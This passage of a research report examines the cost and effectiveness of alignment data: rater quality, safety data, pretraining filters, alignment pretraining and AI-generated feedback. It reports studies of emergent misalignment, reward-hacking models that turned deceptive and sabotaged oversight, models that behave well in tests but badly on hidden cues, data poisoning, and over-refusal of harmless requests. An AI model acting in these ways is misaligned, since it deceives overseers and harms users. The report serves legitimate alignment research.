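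The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The team also trained GPT-3 on T0 and FLAN, two public collections of language tasks. Against a GPT-3 trained only on demonstrations, InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons, while the T0 and FLAN models won 27% and 30%. Some of InstructGPT's lead came from reinforcement learning, which the other two lacked, but the public tasks also had little in common with what customers asked for.

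Results for other kinds of behaviour varied. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked for respect, but did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

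A year later, in *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to find out how little data would be enough. They fine-tuned (further trained) a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 demonstrations, without ratings or reinforcement learning. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, 50 came from an existing collection of tasks, and the researchers wrote the answers to the other 200. Crowd workers compared answers to 300 new prompts and judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time.

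Zhou and colleagues also varied quality while holding quantity fixed. They trained smaller models on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, either filtered or unfiltered, and had ChatGPT grade the results for helpfulness on a six-point scale. The models trained on filtered answers scored half a point higher, while using up to 16 times more filtered data brought no improvement. The filter was a simple program that kept answers with many votes and a suitable length. Because the filtering was automatic and the website's users had voted for free, this gain in quality needed almost no paid labour.

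Meta found something similar when it built a commercial chat model. According to *Llama 2* (2023), results improved notably when the company replaced millions of third-party examples with fewer, better demonstrations from its own vendors. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. In a check of 180 examples, the model's own answers were often as good as the human-written ones, so Meta put more of its annotation effort into ratings. It collected 1.4 million comparisons, and the reward model was still becoming more accurate as the data grew.

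### Is a little good data enough?

Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's success with the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with users. If the hypothesis is true, a careful developer could buy all the examples it needs cheaply.

Later work suggests this is true of style but not of everything else. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) describes post-training Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples and testing them on questions with definite answers. A handful of examples taught the models what a mathematical solution looks like, but their accuracy kept rising with more examples. LIMA's graders might have missed this because they judged general helpfulness.

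*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the idea more precise by measuring how much extra information, as the length of a computer program, someone must add to a model to get good performance on a task. Pretrained models could already reach strong performance, but getting their best performance typically took megabytes to gigabytes of extra information. After post-training, the same performance took far less. Post-training therefore seems to make existing abilities much easier to use, which is more valuable than a change of style.

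Developers can still use much less data if they select examples well. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models trained on a well-chosen 10% of a dataset beat models trained on all of it in nearly every test. But a selection method may have little to do with alignment. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) compared several simple measures of quality and found that the best predictor of an example's usefulness was the share of its text that belonged to the answer rather than the question. A long answer would score well on that measure even if it gave dangerous advice.

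### What more careful rating adds

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of having raters check answers more carefully. The same raters worked on three similar sets of comparisons, with more help each time. The researchers then trained reward models on the results and measured how often the models picked the best of several answers, averaged over a range of tests.

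| What the raters had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new ratings (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and how to judge it | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and AI tools, under a strict checking procedure | 74.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so chance could explain the first gain but not the last one, which is too large. Under the full procedure, raters had to look up factual claims and have an AI tool run any code, but they made the final decision themselves.

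Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons from public datasets did not improve on their starting model, while about 290,000 checked ones were enough to beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times larger than theirs. They also improved their model by using comparisons that had failed the checks, with the winner and loser swapped, so many of the original labels must have been backwards.

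Expertise helps too, but raters also need the right instructions. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected over 40,000 comparisons for the chip maker Nvidia. At least three people rated each pair of answers, and the team discarded pairs on which the raters disagreed widely. Raters of scientific answers needed a relevant degree. A reward model trained on their 4,918 comparisons scored 78.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can pick the correct answer. A model trained on 18,638 comparisons by general raters scored 77.1%. The two groups rated answers to different questions, so expertise may not explain all of the difference.

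The software engineers' ratings were less useful for judging code. On the coding part of another test, JudgeBench, the reward model trained on their comparisons scored 54.8%, compared with 59.5% for the model trained on general raters' comparisons and 66.7% for the one trained on the scientists'. This is probably because the team had told the engineers to reward helpful comments and good style as well as correctness, so the reward model learned to favor all three, while only correctness counts on the test.

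A developer can also get more out of ratings it already has. *RE-PO* (2025) introduces a method that estimates each rater's reliability and gives less weight to unreliable raters. On a dataset with 227 raters, the method raised a small Llama model's win rate, corrected for answer length, from 36.7% to 41.1% on a test of general helpfulness. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports similar benefits from a related method.

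There is plenty of unreliable data to correct. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF are wrong. That seems high, since random labels would be 50% wrong, and the estimate may count honest disagreements as errors. But Anthropic did choose quantity over strict checking. Its researchers, quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), hoped that diversity and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as worthwhile as a smaller, more carefully validated dataset. This was reasonable in 2022 but is less so now. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) points out that reward models often judge better than non-expert raters already, so only the best ratings can improve them.

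Even excellent raters can't express a preference for an answer they never see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want religious comfort and others a secular reply. If raters see only secular answers, their ratings won't show that anyone wanted a religious one.

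Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the English answers of 21 leading models fitted only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. The team used this method to collect Community Alignment, a free dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Prompting this way adds almost nothing to the cost of a rating.

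### Refusing harmful requests

To test the effect of safety data on Llama 2, Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added between zero and about 100,000 safety examples. The model's safety score rose a great deal, while its helpfulness score stayed the same. This is good evidence that adding safety data can make a model's answers safer without a large loss in performance, although the scores came from Meta's own reward models, which were trained on the same kind of ratings.

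More safety data also made the model refuse more harmless requests. These refusals were very rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but much more common on 210 prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as one asking for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. A model trained only to refuse would do well on a safety test but annoy its users, so developers need examples of harmless requests that sound alarming.

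Training on very few safety examples leaves obvious gaps in a model's safety. LIMA's training data included 13 refusals, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, including only six of the ten with malicious intent. It sometimes refused outright when the bad intention was plain. But when a user asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet at night, LIMA recommended a sedating drug and gave advice on using it.

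### Why raters can reward flattery and confident mistakes

A rating records which answer a person preferred, and people sometimes prefer a false one. Suppose one answer to a question about drug doses is correct but admits some uncertainty, and another is wrong but confident and detailed. A rater who lacks the knowledge or time to check may well choose the second. RLHF on such ratings then makes confident, wrong answers more common.

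Raters can favor flattery for a similar reason. Zhou and colleagues asked raters to imagine they had written the prompt themselves. This is a sensible way to judge helpfulness, but someone who imagines having written a business plan may prefer praise to a list of its flaws, so even a rater who follows the instruction conscientiously could teach the model to flatter.

Hiring more raters corrects random mistakes but not shared ones. If 60% of raters would pick the confident wrong answer, a majority of three raters picks it 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it about 98% of the time. Discarding comparisons that raters disagree on has the same weakness, because it keeps the mistakes that everyone makes.

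The preference for long answers is a well-measured example. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia trained one reward model on all their English comparisons. It chose the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. The accuracy of a second reward model, trained on comparisons in other languages, fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

The team then used each reward model to train the same language model. The English reward model was more easily misled by length, but the language model trained with it scored higher on Arena Hard, a test of general helpfulness (87.0 to 69.8). The two reward models had learned from different questions, so length may not explain the gap. But a developer who looked only at helpfulness would have chosen the reward model that was worse at rejecting long wrong answers.

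Some ratings may not reflect a real opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer survey questions, especially about values, without having a settled view. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

Careful rating can still make models more honest when the facts are easy to check. InstructGPT clearly made up less information on tasks where raters had the source text, and Liu and colleagues' raters had to look up factual claims. Careful rating is much less likely to help when an answer takes far longer to check than to read, as with a long legal brief or a scientific argument. Paying raters to spend more time helps when answers are slow to check, but even careful raters can't identify the right answer if nobody knows it yet.

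### What bad examples do

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on wrong answers in any of these fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Subtle errors did slightly more harm than absurd ones, and they are also harder for developers to find.

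The OpenAI team think the cause lies in pretraining, where a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including unpleasant ones. Giving bad advice fits an unpleasant character, so training on bad advice strengthens the whole character. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they called the "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

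They also mixed good and bad answers in a dataset of fixed size. Subtly wrong health advice caused misalignment when it made up 25% of the data, and insecure code did so at 75%. Few developers would knowingly accept error rates that high, and these wrong answers were deliberately generated with a model. After training on harmless datasets written by people, GPT-4o became only mildly misaligned and slightly incoherent. But the toxic persona was more active when just 5% of the data was bad, a level at which behavioural tests showed no problem.

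Bad examples can reduce honesty as well. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

It is less clear whether the purpose of the examples matters. In Betley and colleagues' study, comparable control datasets did not cause the problem. But in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), models gave misaligned answers about 2–5% of the time after training on insecure code and about 5–8% of the time after training on an "educational" version. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the educational version may be no worse, but it was not clearly safer. Developers teaching a model about security flaws can't assume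 that an educational purpose will prevent misalignment.

### Can good examples repair the damage?

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reversed the effect in a model misaligned by training on insecure code. Training it on 120 examples of secure code cut misaligned answers to 0.1%. Using 120 correct health answers instead cut them to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code. If this worked in general, repairing a model would cost almost nothing compared with the rest of its post-training.

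In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model first on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, and it stayed aligned when they tried to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. Their experiment used a different model and different data from OpenAI's, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but it does mean that 120 examples is not a safe estimate of how many a repair needs.

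A repair can also hide the problem without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports tests of three common remedies, including mixing harmless data with the bad data and training on helpful, honest and harmless examples afterwards. The treated models could pass the usual tests, but were as broadly misaligned as untreated models when certain cues appeared in the prompt. This is the closest evidence on how models behave when unobserved. A model whose behaviour depends on such cues could act well in every test and badly in use, even without detecting that it is being tested.

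Screening the data beforehand also has limits. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model. Clarke and colleagues show in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that diluting poisoned data, which someone has altered to give a model a hidden trait, can strengthen its effect. A low share of bad examples therefore doesn't guarantee safety. Clarke's team used small models and mostly harmless traits, such as a preference for owls, but they say the effect can also arise naturally.

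Flawed grading can have similar effects without any bad examples. When OpenAI's researchers trained models to cheat on programming tasks, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, even though they scored 0% on the main test of misalignment. The slow work of closing loopholes in RL environments may therefore make a model more honest as well as better at programming. A developer who cared only about ability would pay for much of that work anyway.

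Testing for each failure separately is a partial answer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used separate tests to measure ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks. But Anthropic notes that such tests are only proxies for real-world misalignment. A developer who buys better data can show that the scores improved, but needs further evidence that the model will behave as well in situations the tests don't cover.

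## Does selecting the pretraining text make models safer?

Removing text about a dangerous subject from pretraining reduces a model's knowledge of that subject, with little downside. Removing toxic or generally harmful text works less well, and has sometimes made models easier to misuse. Adding text about an AI behaving well has improved models' behavior more, though a small amount of contrary post-training data can cancel the effect. Almost none of this requires buying human writing, because programs filter the existing text and other models write the added text.

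Korbak and colleagues started this line of work in 2023. They scored pretraining text by how well it matched human preferences and put a marker for the score in front of it, so that the marker could later steer the model towards text that people prefer. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that this made models of around 100 million parameters less toxic than fine-tuning did. But *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a model still learns from the harmful text, which a filter would remove altogether, so a jailbreak may bring out what it learned.

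### How a pretraining filter works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered pretraining data to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. A pretraining corpus has hundreds of millions of documents, and having a large model read each one would take too much compute, so they filtered in two steps. First, a simple program searched every document for terms on a blocklist and kept any document with fewer than two. The blocklist held 6,178 technical terms that a Llama model had extracted from 15,231 papers on such subjects. The remaining documents went to a classifier, a small language model that scores from 0 to 1 how likely a document is to contain dangerous knowledge. The developer chooses a threshold and removes every document that scores above it.

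A low threshold misses fewer dangerous documents but removes more harmless ones. In midtraining, the last phase of pretraining, which uses better text, the team's blocklist flagged 93,600 of every million documents. The classifier removed 49,600 of these at a threshold of 0.0105, but only 20,200 at 0.5.

Suppose 10,000 of the million documents are dangerous. In a test, the blocklist found 98.2% of dangerous documents, so it would flag 9,821 of them. Suppose also that the classifier gives 99% of those a score above 0.0105 and 90% a score above 0.5.

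| Filter | Documents removed | Dangerous ones missed | Harmless ones removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist only | 93,600 | 179 | 83,779 |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | 49,600 | 277 | 39,877 |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 20,200 | 1,161 | 11,361 |

In every row of the table, most of the removed documents are harmless. In the team's own test, where more than a third of the documents were dangerous, only 56% of the documents the blocklist flagged were harmless. Dangerous documents are much rarer on the web, so even a fairly accurate filter removes a lot of ordinary biology text.

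### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. Their strictest filter used only a blocklist and removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. It lowered the score on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology from 43.0% to 35.4% (guessing would score 25%). On a version that hid the list of options, the score fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, no better than guessing. The average over four general tests fell only slightly, from 56.1% to 55.5%. When the team added a classifier in midtraining, the general average was 57.9%, and the filter worked about as well as the blocklist alone.

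The team cared most about open models, which anyone can download and retrain. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of hostile training. The models trained on filtered text resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The team admits that this isn't very much training, and an attacker who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more. Finding good training text may be harder for the attacker than paying for the computing.

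The version of the filter that used the most compute added 0.83% to the compute for one model, counted in arithmetic operations. Its share of the chip bill was probably larger. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 chip hours, compared with 15,632 for training a model. At $3 an hour, that is about $8,600 for filtering and $47,000 for training. The share should fall for larger models, because the work of filtering grows only with the amount of text, while training also grows with the number of parameters. For a model ten times larger trained on the same text, filtering would cost about 2% as much as training.

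Chen and colleagues tested a similar filter at Anthropic, on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of the six kinds of classifier they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet following written instructions did best on test documents, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned model did almost as well. They chose to use the small model alone after finding that a filter in which Sonnet double-checked what the small model had flagged did not reduce harmful knowledge at all. This may be because the test documents were model-written and differed from real web pages.

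Filtering lowered the accuracy of a medium-sized model on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. The post calls this a 33% reduction, because it removes a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 33%

Scores for general knowledge, prose, code and mathematics did not drop significantly. The result is modest in absolute terms, and the unfiltered model had little knowledge to begin with. The post does not report the share of text removed or the cost.

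More precise filters seem to work better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The token-filtered model scored about as well as chance on medical exams but matched the unfiltered model on other subjects.

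Filtering knowledge out of the pretraining text also makes a model worse at legitimate uses of that knowledge. Rathi and Radford's filtered model answered ordinary health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. Medicine was only a test case, but filtering out virology would cause a similar problem, because papers that could help someone misuse a virus also help people develop vaccines.

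Filtered models can also get the missing knowledge from documents supplied while they are in use. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A chatbot with a search tool could find such papers by itself, although a person with the same tool could find them too. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, kept the models from using the abstracts. No combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

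### Removing toxic text

Developers have filtered out abusive language for longer than they have filtered out weapons research, but the results are less convincing. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that a filter that kept 90.8% of the Pile, an older public corpus, lowered the model's score for producing toxic text by 18.1 points. The model also became slightly worse at recognising toxic text.

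That second effect may matter more than it seems. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on clean web text, with up to 25% added from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. It then tried to make the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100, from an automatic rating tool, for models trained with no 4chan text and with 10%.

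| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Training on demonstrations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preference data | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means adjusting the model's internal activity while it writes, to push it away from toxic language. Li and colleagues think it works better on the model trained with toxic text because that model had enough examples of abuse to learn to represent it separately from other things, so suppressing it does less damage to everything else. Weak steering barely reduced the ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering reduced it more in the model trained with toxic text than in the clean one. The benefit of steering shrank when the share of toxic text went above 10%, and the right share for a large model is unknown.

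Maini and colleagues found a similar problem with harmful text in general. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them all the same safety post-training, after which attacks almost never worked. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, as a customer might, and attacked them again. Attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time on the model pretrained on unfiltered text, and 43.8% of the time on the model pretrained on only the safest text.

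Rewriting harmful pages worked better than removing them. The team had a Llama model turn the pages into explanations of why the content was harmful. For example, a web page showing a historical postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Adding these pages to the safe text cut the attack success rate to 33.6%. Examples of refusals cut it to 25.1%, and short moral lessons to 20.0%. The final version was also pretrained with warning markers in unsafe text and, when generating text, avoided any continuation likely to produce a marker, which cut the rate to 8.4%.

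The final model did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, and Maini and colleagues found no increase in needless refusals. However, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) later measured needless refusals at 33.2% for this model and 13.6–17.2% for their own in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for virology but not for abuse because knowledge and conduct differ. Precise facts come from a few documents, and a model that never reads them can't easily work them out. Rudeness or a willingness to help a criminal requires no special facts, so a model can learn it from almost anything. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) similarly argues that a model can combine entirely safe text into unsafe behaviour. The evidence fits this explanation fairly well. Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions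 better than unfiltered ones, so removing knowledge need not make a model harder to correct.

### Adding text about how an AI should behave

The web contains many stories about AI systems that lie, seize power or resist being switched off. *Alignment Pretraining* tests whether training a model on them teaches it to act the same way. The researchers trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, then asked each to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

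| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices | On subjects with no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| About 9% removed, mostly text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The researchers generated the added documents from the test questions themselves, so the middle column partly measures the models' recall of those documents. The last column is better evidence, because none of the added documents covered its questions. The improvement also persisted after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the added documents about aligned AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered data.

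Adding the documents lowered the average score on seven general tests from 49% to between 45% and 47%. Training each model several times was too expensive, so some of that loss may be due to chance. The method also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow set of bad examples. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task.

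Minder and colleagues tried a different kind of addition in August 2026. They used a Qwen model to insert a short comment into each of 51 million web documents, about a tenth of the corpus. Each comment judged the text from the viewpoint of an assistant with a written set of values. The comments added only 0.55% to the corpus. The team trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and tested it on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. The model chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than a model trained without the comments. Masking out harmful text, 5.5% of the tokens, brought no such improvement. The comments had lowered risky choices by only about 2 points in a smaller model with less training, so small experiments may understate the method's effect.

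The two studies differ on how well adding text late in training works. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding documents in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as adding them throughout: models made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2%. A developer could therefore treat an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Minder and colleagues found that comments added late were enough to make models resist jailbreaks but did not improve their responses to the dilemmas. Their dilemmas were less similar to the training text, which may explain the difference.

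*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test and the least encouraging. It used models with up to 110 billion parameters. The team invented a world in which an AI chooses which ship to send on a trading run, and trained the model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the choice that followed the charter also made the most profit. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

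Then they changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that profit took priority. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter, so a developer who only talked to it would not have noticed the change.

The charter's effect was also weak for rules that were covered in the pretraining text but not in the fine-tuning examples. Pretraining on the charter raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to only 53%, even though all the fine-tuning examples followed the charter. Baines and colleagues used an invented setting and a shorter post-training than the leading developers do, so real models may be more robust. But their result means that cheap pretraining text can't replace careful post-training data. A developer who relies on such text still has to pay someone to check that not even 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradict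 it.

### Who labelled the text, and what it cost

| Experiment | Source of labels or added text | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Papers from an existing benchmark, with more examples from Llama and Claude | 24,453 papers on dangerous subjects |
| Chen and colleagues | Test documents from Claude | A manual check of flagged samples |
| Rathi and Radford | Automatic labels from a model's internal activity | None reported |
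| Maini and colleagues | 10,000 labels from GPT-4, rewriting by Llama | None for the main classifier |
| Li and colleagues | The website the text came from | None for pretraining |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | A blocklist, and documents from six models | None for the main result |
| Minder and colleagues | Maini and colleagues' classifier, comments from Qwen | Human review while designing the comments |

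Only the biology filter relied on a large amount of expert work. Its classifier learned from 198,184 documents, of which 74,272 came from the benchmark's two collections of papers, one on dangerous subjects and one on general biology. A Llama model had labelled or rewritten the rest. The benchmark's creators reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. That is many times the cost of running the filter, but researchers can obtain the papers for free. A filter for another subject, such as nerve agents, might need a new collection.

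Paying people to write the added text would have cost far more than generating it with a model. The aligned documents in *Alignment Pretraining* came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or 4.1 billion words. At $2,100 per million words, the minimum-wage rate for typing, they would have cost almost $9 million. Generating them all with a 32-billion-parameter model would have taken about 1% of the computing for one training run, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token. A training run took about 20,000 chip hours, or $60,000 at $3 an hour, so generating the documents would have cost well under $10,000 even if the chips ran a tenth as efficiently as in training.

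Rewriting a large part of the web takes more computing. Maini and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to produce 100 billion tokens. By the same estimate, this took about 16% as much computing as training their small model on a trillion tokens. For a 100-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, the rewriting would take about 0.3% as much computing as the training.

As with FineWeb, finding a filter or mixture that works costs more than applying it, because each new one tested requires training another model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such experiments as potentially expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. At $60,000 a model, ten attempts at the scale of *Alignment Pretraining* would cost $600,000, and a large developer would want to test bigger models.

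Filtering could also make a model less capable. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) presents evidence that a language model can perform best with no quality filter. If that holds for the largest models, a rival that kept every document would have an advantage, especially as new text becomes scarce. Removing 8–9% of documents with the biology blocklist made little difference to the performance of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, but no one has published the same comparison for a leading model.

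Some developers still filter mainly for older concerns. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes automatic removal of duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters aimed at individual harms to future training. A developer with no interest in safety would also remove duplicates, and might remove personal data for legal reasons. But it would have no reason to remove virology papers, so the whole cost of a filter for weapons-related text is part of the alignment tax.

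## Can AI-written data replace human data for less?

Comparing two answers costs about a cent with a model, over a dollar with a crowd worker and perhaps twenty dollars with an expert. For refusals, summaries and everyday helpfulness, training on the model's choices has worked about as well as training on people's, and sometimes better. It works less well when the model makes the same mistake every time. People still have to write the rules and check the results.

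### From written principles to training data

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a model at Anthropic to avoid harm without any human labels of what was harmful. They wrote 16 short principles and started with a model that human feedback had made helpful but not safe. They gave it prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommended an app. When told to criticise this answer, it wrote that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. It then rewrote the answer to advise against hacking the network. The researchers generated four such revisions for each of 182,831 prompts and fine-tuned a pretrained model on them.

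In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model picked the less harmful one according to a randomly chosen principle. The reward model learned about harm from these choices instead of human ratings, and the rest was ordinary RLHF.

Crowd workers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm, and it almost never gave evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". The comparison somewhat favored the new model, though, because the workers who produced the human labels had tended to reward evasive answers, while the testers had instructions to prefer answers that explained the objection. With too much training, the new model also became preachy and told many users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

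Bai and colleagues still used 135,296 human comparisons to teach helpfulness. Their cheap AI-generated labels replaced human labels for harmlessness, which a developer with no interest in safety would not have bought, so the saving lowers the alignment tax.

Written principles can also address behaviour that raters overlook. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) notes that human feedback may not remove subtle problems, such as a model saying that it wants power or its own survival. Feedback from a model that followed written principles prevented such statements, though this is much weaker evidence about what the model would do than about what it says.

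Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared AI and human labels directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They showed a large model a text and two candidate answers, asked it to reason about which was better, and recorded the probability it gave to each. The order of the answers affected the result, so they asked again with the order reversed and averaged the two results. If the model gave answer A a probability of 80% when A came first and 50% when it came second, the label for A would be 65%.

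Human evaluators then compared the trained models with the starting model, or rated their answers as harmless or harmful:

| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The small differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. AI labels did as well as human ones even though the reward model trained on AI labels predicted people's choices between summaries less accurately (74%, compared with 79%).

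Both methods use the principles or instructions only to produce labels, and the final model never learns their text. OpenAI changed this for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. As OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains, the developer puts the relevant part of a written safety policy in front of each prompt, and a model writes reasoning and an answer that refer to it. A second model, which can also read the policy, scores the results, and the developer discards the poor ones. The developer then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so the model must learn to recall the policy itself. After that, the developer trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the same second model to give the rewards.

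Nobody had to write the reasoning or the answers. OpenAI reported that its o1 model was better than GPT-4o at resisting jailbreaks and also refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 was better at reasoning in general, so the new data may not account for all of the improvement. *STAR-1* (2025) describes an open version of the method that uses only about 1,000 examples. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that larger models wrote fewer harmful examples for the training set.

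Developers have kept using these methods alongside human data. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 lists human feedback and Constitutional AI. OpenAI used deliberative alignment for gpt-oss, the open models it released in August 2025. The Swiss team behind Apertus aligned it with principles drawn from Swiss constitutional values, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). None of these descriptions gives the share of labels that came from people. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) advises beginners to try AI feedback first, but says larger operations will probably add human feedback eventually.

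### The price of 100,000 comparisons

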